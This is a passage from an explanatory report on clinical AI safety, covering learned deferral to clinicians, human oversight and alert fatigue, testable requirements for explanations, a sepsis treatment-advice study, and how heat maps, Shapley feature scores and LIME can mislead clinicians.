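With a fixed rule, a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Learned deferral also accounts for the clinicians' accuracy, using a second model to assign each case to the AI or a clinician. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, developers can train this second model with only the AI's predictions on a set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the true answers. For instance, if radiologists are right more often than the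 AI when its score is between 0.3 and 0.6, the system learns to send them the images in that range.

The best-known example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. The developers tested it on past mammograms from the UK, where two readers normally examine each image and an arbitrator settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than that procedure without missing more cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The radiologists had made their diagnoses without CoDoC, so the result assumes that they would read a mammogram the same way if CoDoC deferred it to them. Jabbour and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption.

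How many cases a system defers also matters. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to a learning-to-defer algorithm. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), their method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for a version without the estimate at the same accuracy. A hospital whose radiologists are already behind could perhaps cope with reviewing 36% of patients but not 69%.

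Later systems leave even less to the radiologist. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring, so combining them could make use of both strengths.

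A prospective study has since tested a simpler division of work in breast screening. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI excluded about two-thirds of the mammograms as low-risk and radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the proportion of women called back for further tests rose by nearly as much. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real radiologists knew which images they were getting. But no radiologist looks at the excluded mammograms, so a cancer in that group may not be found until the woman has symptoms or attends her next screening.

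*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds another option, in which the system can send an image to a clinician with or without the AI's output. This is a sensible response to automation bias, since the system can withhold output that would probably mislead. The paper also claims to be the first to evaluate learned deferral on real medical data labelled by clinicians. That claim is hard to reconcile with CoDoC, whose developers also used clinicians' diagnoses.

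### What a person needs to catch an error

Nearly all of these controls ultimately depend on a person. In its 2026 draft, ISO calls human oversight critical for the safe use of devices that can act with little user involvement. Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that people often treat a "human in the loop" as a sufficient safeguard without working out how the human and the AI will share the task. For human oversight to work, the person needs four things.

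The doctor needs time to examine each patient the alert flags. The sepsis alert in the example fires for 1,825 patients a year, or five a day. If a proper examination takes 20 minutes, the alert requires 100 minutes of a doctor's time every day. If the hospital has not freed up that time, the control recorded in its log is not in place.

The doctor also needs information that does not come from the software. If the laboratory has attached another patient's blood count to the record, the score and its explanation will both be based on the wrong result, and they will still agree. She can discover the mistake only from the patient or the original sample. A second AI system is a doubtful substitute for these sources. Workshop participants asked how anyone would know which model is right if two disagree, and what would happen if both were wrong.

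Authority means that a clinician can act on her doubts about the AI's output. A resident who suspects a bleed on a scan the AI did not flag must be able to keep the patient overnight without first persuading a consultant. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals to give clinicians this authority, but a resident may not have it in practice if the rota leaves her nobody senior to call.

Finally, she needs to be able to diagnose unaided, a skill that may fade if the software makes most of the diagnoses. ISO's draft therefore lists instructions for monitoring and maintaining users' skills among its examples of information for safety. Teaching clinicians about AI is not enough, as *OmniMed-Jev* cites research in which biased or overconfident outputs made clinicians less accurate even after AI-literacy training. Workshop participants also warned that a little knowledge can make users overconfident, and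 advised manufacturers to design for people with minimal expertise.

### Alert fatigue and other new hazards

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks or affects existing ones. For decision support, the most familiar example is alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false or unimportant alerts begin to ignore the correct ones.

In the sepsis example, staff using the alert recognise 90 cases late, including 40 that it flagged. If fatigue lowers the share of flagged cases that they recognise in time from 90% to 75%, the flagged late cases rise to 100 and the total to 150, the same as without the alert. Below 75%, the hospital would be better off switching the alert off, even though the software is as accurate as before.

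Each added control that displays a message makes alert fatigue worse. If an input check produces a warning for one admission in ten, staff will see 1,000 more messages a year. Controls against fatigue also have side effects. The hospital in the sample hazard log silences repeat alerts for eight hours, so a patient who gets worse three hours after a dismissed alert will not trigger another. The log needs an entry for this hazard, perhaps with an exception that allows a repeat alert when the score rises sharply.

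### Verifying a control

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify that it has implemented a risk control and, separately, that the control is effective. For an input check, the manufacturer could test implementation by submitting a record without a blood count and seeing whether the software withholds a score. To test effectiveness, it could count, in a silent run, how many wrong scores the check prevents and how many correct ones it blocks.

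ISO's draft suggests several ways to test machine learning systems. Testers can submit a patient's record, change only the age, sex or race, and see whether the diagnosis changes. A changed diagnosis may be medically justified, so a clinician has to interpret it. Testers can also use synthetic data to simulate a hazard that is rare in real records, although such data cover only the problems someone thought of. If the risk control is to restore the previous version after a bad update, the team can rehearse doing so and test the restored software.

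Risk controls that depend on how people respond should be tested with those people. ISO recommends usability evaluation to verify that users can intervene effectively and that the software's steps are transparent enough. To test an abstention message, the hospital would compare how many sepsis cases nurses recognise in time with the message and with no software at all. Until the hospital has run a similar test of an explanation, it should record the explanation in the hazard log as implemented but leave the likelihood of harm unchanged.

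## Specifying what clinicians need an explanation to do

A hospital can test an explanation only if somebody has written down what it is supposed to achieve. A requirement such as "A resident can find out within 20 seconds whether a sepsis alert is based on an old blood count" is testable because testers can time residents doing the task, whereas "The software shall be transparent" gives them nothing to measure.

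### The five parts of a requirement

A testable requirement names the user, the decision, the time available, the error to catch and the action the explanation should permit. In the sample hazard log, a doctor treats a patient for sepsis while she bleeds after an operation, because a fast pulse and low blood pressure fit both conditions. A requirement for that hazard might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
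|---|---|
| User | The resident who covers the surgical wards at night |
| Decision | Whether to treat the patient for sepsis or look for another cause |
| Time | 20 seconds, on the way to the bedside |
| Error to catch | The score is high because the patient is bleeding |
| Action | Check the wound and the latest blood count, and call the surgeon if they suggest bleeding |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that explainability becomes clinically actionable only when it helps people understand when to accept, question or disregard a recommendation. The information clinicians need depends on what they are about to do. To check a fact, a resident needs the value, when it was measured and its source. To order a test, she needs to know which missing result could change the decision. To override an alert, she needs a reason she can write in the notes and defend the next morning.

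Each requirement covers one error, so a warning about bleeding won't help the resident notice that a blood count belongs to another patient. To catch that error, the resident needs to see the name and time on the sample. A tool with ten serious hazards could need ten requirements, and no screen can meet them all in 20 seconds. Their priority should follow the risk ratings in the hazard log.

The possible actions also depend on the hospital. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations are critical in poorer countries, where doctors often lack the tests and specialists they would use to confirm an output. The need is greater there, but a doctor who cannot order the test is also less likely to discover that a convincing explanation is wrong. The requirement for an explanation therefore has to specify something she can check with the resources she has.

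### Why treatment advice is harder to check

Clinicians can often check a diagnosis because there is usually a fact about the patient to look for. A radiologist can look for blood in the area of a scan that an AI tool has highlighted, and a biopsy shows whether a lump is cancer. Some diagnoses, such as sepsis, are harder to check.

When a tool recommends a treatment, clinicians see only the outcome of the treatment they actually give. Suppose the tool recommends vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels, and the doctor gives intravenous fluids instead. If the patient dies, nobody learns whether vasopressors would have saved her.

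Past records don't settle the question either, because doctors chose those treatments for a reason. These hypothetical figures describe 200 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure:

| Patients | Deaths with fluids alone | Deaths with vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| More ill | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

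Patients given vasopressors do better than those given fluids in both severity groups but worse overall, because doctors gave vasopressors mostly to the sicker patients. If the records do not capture how ill each patient was, a model can learn only from the overall results in the bottom row and will favour fluids. A perfectly faithful explanation of its advice would not expose the mistake. An explanation of treatment advice should therefore also state which patients the comparison includes and what the records left out.

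### A study of a sepsis treatment tool

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use a tool of this kind. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known reinforcement learning model, and trained it on the records of 18,143 patients with sepsis. A reinforcement learning model learns which actions tend to lead to a reward, in this case the patient's survival. Every four hours, the AI Clinician assigns a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

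Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four real past patients. They made the first decision without AI. For the second, the screen showed the model's recommendation in a sentence. For the third, it added a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to the patient's assigned state. For the fourth, it replaced that chart with five possible treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often past clinicians had chosen them. The team picked moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

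Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the sentence alone, and they reported a larger boost to their confidence. But the chart hardly changed their choices: they matched the full recommendation in about 42% of decisions with either display, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. A hospital that judged the chart only by whether staff liked it would have considered it a success without learning that it had little effect on decisions.

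The study always presented the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the better ratings. With only 24 decisions per display, it could also have missed a modest effect on the choices.

The recordings were more informative than the percentages. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed it completely or dismissed it, depending on how unsure they felt, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve considered the parts of the recommendation separately, which the researchers had not expected and called "negotiation." One started with the suggested vasopressors, then added fluids after noticing the patient had received none. Another agreed with the vasopressors in principle but wanted to try fluids for a couple of hours first.

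Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of these patterns to appropriate reliance. That is plausible, since negotiators weighed several options and used what they knew about the patient. But nobody knows the right treatment for these four patients, so the study cannot show that negotiators chose better. Also, the model scores a complete plan for the next four hours, so a doctor who uses half of it now and postpones the rest is giving a treatment that the model may never have scored. Even good evidence for the original plan would not apply to that treatment.

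Another problem with the chart of measurements was that it showed why the software had placed a patient in a particular state, while the clinicians wanted to know why that state called for one treatment over another. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The doubt was reasonable, and nothing in the chart addressed it. Writing down the requirement "help the doctor choose between fluids and vasopressors" beforehand would have ruled out the chart. The ranked treatments came closer to meeting that requirement, although some clinicians worried that showing what others had done would pass on common mistakes.

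Much of what the clinicians said would help was unrelated to the model's inner workings. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside. They would raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to find out whether she would respond to fluid, and they trusted those results more than anything the software had. Some also wanted to know how ill the patient looked, which was missing from the records in the example above. The clinicians found the doses odd (one compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her") and thought four hours was too long to commit to a risky treatment. Several wanted a published trial before they would trust the tool at all.

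### What clinicians say they want

Newer studies have mostly covered warnings and predictions. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff published between 2020 and 2024.

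Above all, clinicians want something they can act on. Ten of the 14 Australians asked for trends in measurements such as breathing rate, rather than routine facts they already know, such as the length of the stay. In eight of the studies Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, staff wanted actionable information, including next steps and factors that treatment could change. One clinician complained that nobody can do anything about a history of high blood pressure.

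Clinicians' wish for an explanation to show which factors to change is understandable but somewhat dangerous, because a factor that predicts an illness need not cause it. A drug that slows the pulse could lower a patient's sepsis score while the infection spreads. Van Dort and colleagues note that most of the models were not designed to show which factors to change. A developer who puts "fast pulse" at the top of the list should therefore make clear that it is a reason to examine the patient, not a target for treatment.

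Nine of the reviewed studies found that staff also use explanations to check the output. Staff often do this by asking whether the reasons match their own, and 12 of the 14 Australians linked trust to this kind of agreement. But a doctor who has wrongly decided that a patient has sepsis will easily accept a list of signs that fit sepsis. Explanations should therefore be required to include at least one fact that counts against the output, if the record contains one.

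Rahman and colleagues also showed their participants two explanations of the same alert from different methods. For one patient, the first method listed the vital sign that had triggered the alert at the top, and the second omitted it. The clinicians were not very concerned about this difference as long as the alert was correct. But the researchers had chosen only correct alerts. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether an alert is correct, and an explanation that omits the decisive measurement could lead a nurse to check the wrong thing.

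Participants in the MHRA workshop of March 2025 agreed that an explanation must make gaps in its data visible, so that clinicians can judge how complete the information is before they act. Doctors in one reviewed study missed such a gap when they used a tool that scored disease severity on chest X-rays. They wrongly assumed that the score also took into account the vital signs and laboratory results on the same screen. A doctor who believes that a score already includes a worrying blood result may give that result too little weight.

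The evidence on layout supports brevity. Half of the Australians wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Five of the reviewed studies described clinicians' experience with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and in four of them clinicians had trouble reading the results. One doctor doubted that the evidence could support a risk estimate as precise as 58.6%.

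To avoid overload, workshop participants proposed a summary that lets users "drill down" for more detail. They expected the detailed reasoning to take a long time to read at first, but less as a team got used to the tool. However, a resident who suspects nothing wrong has no reason to look past the summary, so it should include the fact most likely to expose a dangerous error.

What people need from an explanation also depends on their role. According to the workshop participants, developers need to find and fix faults, regulators need proof that the system is safe, and clinicians need to judge whether a suggestion fits medical practice. Patients mostly want a clear account of their options and the side effects. The participants suggested that the MHRA develop separate criteria for each group. Within a ward, a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs less from an explanation than the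 doctor who then chooses a treatment.

Seniority is a less reliable guide to who needs an explanation. Some of the Australian clinicians thought that junior staff would need explanations more, but in the sepsis treatment study, how clinicians used the advice did not appear to depend on experience. The two clinicians who always accepted part of the advice were both senior physicians. A hospital that tests an explanation only on junior staff could miss clinicians who respond this way.

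### Whether individual explanations are needed at all

Some critics would drop explanations of individual outputs and focus on validation, which tests whether a tool works on real patients. Medicine already judges drugs this way. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also seriously misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. These critics argue that a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to interpret will miss diseases that the better model would have found.

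A second argument, made by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and her co-authors, is that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but for a single patient users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition (summarised in Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*). Ghassemi would instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, as recommended in *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's coverage of a talk she gave.

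Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can demand thorough validation and still discuss whether a tool needs explanations. They point out that trials often leave out the kinds of patients doctors treat, and that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, giving the example of radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to know how the machine can fail.

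Ghassemi's objection is much stronger for heat maps than for tools that use health records. A radiologist cannot tell from a highlighted area of an image what the model responded to. With health records, the software can list a named value whose meaning is plain, such as a patient's glucose level, and the doctor can look it up and decide whether it makes sense as a reason.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve clinicians' working understanding of an opaque model and help them justify their decisions. Clinicians need to do this because a patient may ask why she is getting a drug, or a colleague may contest the choice. But if the approximation is wrong, a doctor who relies on it unknowingly gives the patient a false reason. It is safer for the doctor to cite the patient's own test results and the evidence for the treatment.

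Both sides of the debate over explainability could make more use of the comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows that it can damage the kidneys and that she must measure its level in the blood. Similarly, a doctor who uses an AI tool needs to know where it fails and whether this patient is one of those cases. To judge that, she needs validation results broken down by type of patient and the facts the software used, but seldom an explanation of how it calculated its result. Sceptics of explainability have little reason to object to showing those facts, and most of what its supporters want for the individual patient depends on them.

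How much influence the software has remains in dispute. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### An emergency and a planned decision

Suppose a woman's blood pressure collapses at three in the morning, and a tool like the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors. The resident has a few minutes to decide while handling several other tasks. She cannot assess an argument about 750 patient states in that time, so the FDA's view that time-critical decisions leave no room for independent review seems right here. If a trial had shown that more patients survive when doctors follow the tool, following it would be a sensible default. But when Sivaraman and colleagues ran their study, nobody had tested the AI Clinician prospectively in a clinical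 setting. Without such a trial, the hospital should not use the tool for this decision, even if a chart explains the recommendation.

Even if the tool had succeeded in a trial, the resident would need to know of any obvious reason why this patient might be an exception, such as a recent operation that makes bleeding likely. A one-line warning would be enough, so the sceptics are mostly right about this emergency.

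For example, a cancer team might be discussing a 78-year-old man for whom a recommender such as OncoFlow has proposed a chemotherapy drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The team has days to decide, so it can open the cited trial and find that nobody over 75 took part. It can also see that the software used a kidney test from eight months ago, and repeat the test. The man can say whether three extra months of life would be worth the side effects to him. Validation measures how well the recommendations suit patients on average, so it would not have revealed any of this on its own.

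The case for explanation is therefore stronger when a decision is planned, but the sceptics' warning still applies. A team with plenty of time can also choose a treatment because its rationale is well written. The cited trial shows whether the drug works, and the explanation is useful because it leads the team to that trial.

### Two explanations of the same alert

Return to the resident on the surgical wards. A woman had bowel surgery two days ago, and at 21:00 the sepsis alert fires. She is in fact bleeding. One version of the screen reads:

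> Sepsis score 62.4. Main factors: pulse +0.21, blood pressure +0.17, age +0.08, days in hospital +0.05.

Another reads:

> Possible sepsis: examine now. Since 18:00 her pulse has risen from 84 to 118 and her systolic pressure has fallen from 126 to 92. Bleeding can cause the same changes. The score does not include drain output or any blood count since her operation. Check her abdomen and drain, and repeat the blood count. About one in five alerts here is correct.

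Both explanations could be faithful to the same model, but the resident can only agree or disagree with the first. She could mistake 62.4 for a percentage, and the contributions have no unit she would recognise. She cannot change the patient's age or the days already spent in hospital, and nothing on the screen points to bleeding.

The second explanation meets the requirement in the table. It states the competing diagnosis, which result is missing and how she can get it. If the new count shows blood loss, or the drain is full of blood, she can override the alert and call the surgeon. The explanation is about 60 words long, so most adults could read it in 15 to 20 seconds.

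Only the sentence about pulse and blood pressure describes what drove the score. The warning about bleeding came from the hazard log, and the one-in-five figure came from the hospital's own count of its alerts. Somebody has to keep that figure current and make sure the bleeding warning appears only for patients who have had an operation, or residents will learn to skip it. The extra blood tests also take time and cost money.

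The second version may still fail. A fair trial would compare it with an alert that reads only "Examine this patient now", because a resident who goes straight to the bedside might find the blood in the drain without any explanation.

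## Explaining a prediction: heat maps, feature scores and readable models

One version of the alert on the surgical ward listed "pulse +0.21" and "blood pressure +0.17". Numbers like these are one way to explain a single prediction. Developers can also colour part of a scan, work out what change would have altered the result, show similar past cases, or name the clinical signs that the software detected. These methods usually add an explanation to a model that nobody can read. Developers can instead build a model that is simple enough to read.

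Each method answers a narrow question. Clinicians can be misled even by a correct explanation if they think it answers a different one.

### How software makes a heat map

The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each point in the image, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if that point became slightly brighter. If S is the score and x is the image, the map is ∂S/∂x. For a toy model where S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is 3 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first gets the stronger colour.

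A gradient only measures the effect of small changes. If a large bleed has already pushed the score to a level where it barely moves, darkening one point of the bleed changes almost nothing, and the map may be faint over the most important part of the scan. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up the gradients at steps between a baseline image and the real one, then multiplying each point's total by the difference between that point and the baseline. With a black baseline, black points get no colour, which is a problem when the sign of disease is a dark area.

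Grad-CAM, a method that researchers often use on medical images, works in four steps:

1. The network converts the scan into a coarse grid with many channels, each of which responds to a different pattern.
2. The software averages the gradient of the score over each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
3. In every cell of the grid, it multiplies each channel's value by its weight and adds up the results.
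4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the scan and colours it.

Here is a made-up grid with four cells and two channels:

| Cell | Channel A (weight 0.5) | Channel B (weight −0.2) | Total | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | Strong |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | None |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Faint |

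The radiologist sees a bright patch at the upper left. The lower left cell counted against the finding, but after step 4 it looks the same as the upper right cell, which had no effect.

Real grids are also coarse. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid is typically stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. On a head scan 220 millimetres across, each cell would be about 16 millimetres wide, five times the thickness of the bleed the resident missed in the first example.

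### Tests that randomise the model

A heat map that explains a model should change when the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. Second, they trained a network to memorise randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

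Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed when the network's weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any diagnostic information. A clinician would probably find such a map convincing because it follows the anatomy neatly.

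With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals after randomisation, but the outline of the object was still visible. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

These experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified test, in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. A failure may therefore depend partly on the task and images used in the test. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is useful, since a map can depend on the model's weights and still be useless for spotting the model's mistakes.

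### Agreement with radiologists' marks

A more familiar test compares the heat map with what a radiologist would point to. Saporta and colleagues had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists then marked the most representative point of each finding. The researchers counted how often that point fell inside the outline, and how often the heat map's hottest point did.

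Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' on average and 66% lower for lung lesions. Findings that were small or had complicated shapes were the hardest to locate, so such maps may also do poorly on thin bleeds.

The model detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the hottest point on its heat map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match doesn't show whether the model was using something else in the image or the map misrepresented a model that was using the device. A hospital that rejects a model because its maps look wrong could therefore be rejecting a good model.

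Heat maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the finding's outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network, the type Grad-CAM was designed for, and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96% of NIH cases but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5% of Hanoi cases.

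Results can be much better on other tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the heat map's hottest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases, and that the few lesions the maps missed or barely highlighted were typically under 3 millimetres or low in contrast. A manufacturer therefore needs figures for the finding and type of scan in its intended use.

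Clinicians' ratings of heat maps should cover cases the model got wrong. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung diseases, and rated their plausibility 4.4 out of 5 on average. But the developers had selected only X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the test could not show whether the maps for wrong answers would have looked any different.

### Whether the coloured area drives the prediction

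A heat map can agree perfectly with a radiologist without being faithful to the model. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a brain tumour dataset in which a model can predict the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A map that covers only the tumour could satisfy a radiologist but omit the areas that supplied much of the model's evidence.

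A more direct test is to cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. The tester divides the image into a grid and replaces one square at a time with uniform grey. Covering squares the model relies on produces large changes, and a faithful heat map should give those squares the strongest colour.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) applied this test to a new method called PACE. By a loose measure of overlap, PACE's maps matched radiologists' boxes better than an ordinary class activation map did, but they matched the classifier's behaviour less well. A developer who chose PACE for its overlap alone would get more plausible but less faithful explanations.

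Heat maps for models that combine images and language did particularly badly. These maps usually show attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the image as it produces its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered 256 squares of each X-ray in turn and found that for three versions of Google's MedGemma, the squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. On a second set of X-rays, there was almost no relationship. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so a heat map over the X-ray could hardly explain its answers. Two conventional X-ray classifiers passed the study's checks on location, so the X-rays themselves did not cause the failures.

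Covering squares of an image in grey may change the score simply because the model wasn't trained on images that look like that. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that results also depend on the size of the covered areas, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score for the predicted answer or the correct one. A manufacturer should make these choices before the test and report them with the result.

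### Whether a heat map exposes an error

To help protect patients, a heat map needs to look different when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested for this difference on 303,768 decisions per model. They calculated how concentrated each map was on the chest. For example, if the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the colour, the concentration is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. They then checked whether maps were more concentrated for correct positive findings than for false ones.

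At the NIH and Stanford, the convolutional network's maps were no better than chance at telling correct findings from wrong ones. They did somewhat better in Hanoi, but the model's confidence was still a better guide. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that figure to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH brought negligible improvement at best, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse.

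The way the maps are computed makes this result less surprising. In a network like this one, the map's values, before the software removes the negative ones, add up to the score apart from a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed over the image, and a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map highlights that area.

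Concentration of the colour on the chest is a crude measure. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether a radiologist could look under the colour and see that the lung is clear, which is an important gap. Their findings show that the position of the colour is a poor warning, but not that radiologists gain nothing from it.

A heat map shows a radiologist which area of an image mattered to a prediction, but she still has to guess why. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) describes a map that highlights the lower left of a mole. If the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model used it. But the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, and the model may have relied on that instead, because these appear more often in photographs of moles that a doctor already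 suspected.

### Feature scores and the Shapley formula

For models that use health records, the usual explanation is a list of measurements with a number beside each. Many of these lists rely on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a risk model, the measurements are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average.

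The formula for measurement i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of measurements, and the sum runs over every set S of measurements that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average prediction when the measurements in S have the patient's own values and the rest have values from other patients. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when the software adds measurement i to the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the software could add the measurements.

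Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis from blood lactate and blood pressure. The average risk is 0.10. With only this patient's lactate the prediction is 0.30, with only her blood pressure it is 0.20, and with both it is 0.60. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

- Adding lactate first raises the risk by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and adding it second raises it by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The average is 0.30.
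- Adding blood pressure first raises the risk by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and adding it second raises it by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The average is 0.20.

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between her risk and the average. On their own, the two measurements would add only 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only because she has high lactate and low blood pressure together. The formula gives each measurement half of it, so the two values don't show this combined effect, which a doctor might want to know about.

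With 20 measurements there are more than a million sets, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample of the sets or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### Why the same patient can get different feature scores

The result depends on which other patients provide the average. Suppose the hospital compares the same woman with patients in intensive care, where high lactate is common:

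| | Compared with all inpatients | Compared with intensive care patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| With her lactate only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| With her blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of lactate | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Shapley value of blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Blood pressure is now at the top of the list, although the patient, the model and the predicted risk are the same. A screen that shows feature scores should name the comparison group, or a doctor who moves between wards may misread the list.

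Measurements that rise and fall together cause another problem. Suppose a model uses blood pressure but ignores pulse, and a patient's low pressure raises her predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.30. If the software fills in missing values at random from other patients, it assigns the whole 0.20 increase to blood pressure and none to pulse. These scores reflect what the model does, but to calculate them the software may give the model data for impossible patients, such as one whose average blood pressure is higher than her peak pressure.

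Alternatively, the software can fill in missing values that fit the known ones. Patients with a pulse like hers tend to have low blood pressure, so her pulse alone might raise the expected risk to 0.20. The formula then gives blood pressure 0.15 and pulse 0.05, although the model never uses pulse. A safety officer who wants to know what the model depends on needs the first approach, and should ask the manufacturer which one its software uses.

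Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Suppose predicted risk rises with lactate up to a level of 4 and then stays flat, and a patient's lactate is 8. Copies with a lactate of 7 or 9 have the same predicted risk, so LIME may give lactate almost no weight. Lactate's Shapley value is large, though, because it is calculated by comparing this patient with others whose lactate is normal.

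Explanation methods also disagree on images. For the convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed about which maps concentrated on the chest, but LIME agreed only weakly with either. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, while Grad-CAM differed from both. A manufacturer that tries several methods and ships the one whose output looks most sensible is selecting for plausibility.

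A high feature score from any method does not mean that doctors should treat the measurement itself. Filtering the lactate out of the woman's blood would lower her predicted risk but would not cure her infection.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a clinician might read that there would have been no alert if systolic blood pressure had been 93 instead of 84. This shows how close the case was to the threshold, which feature scores do not show.

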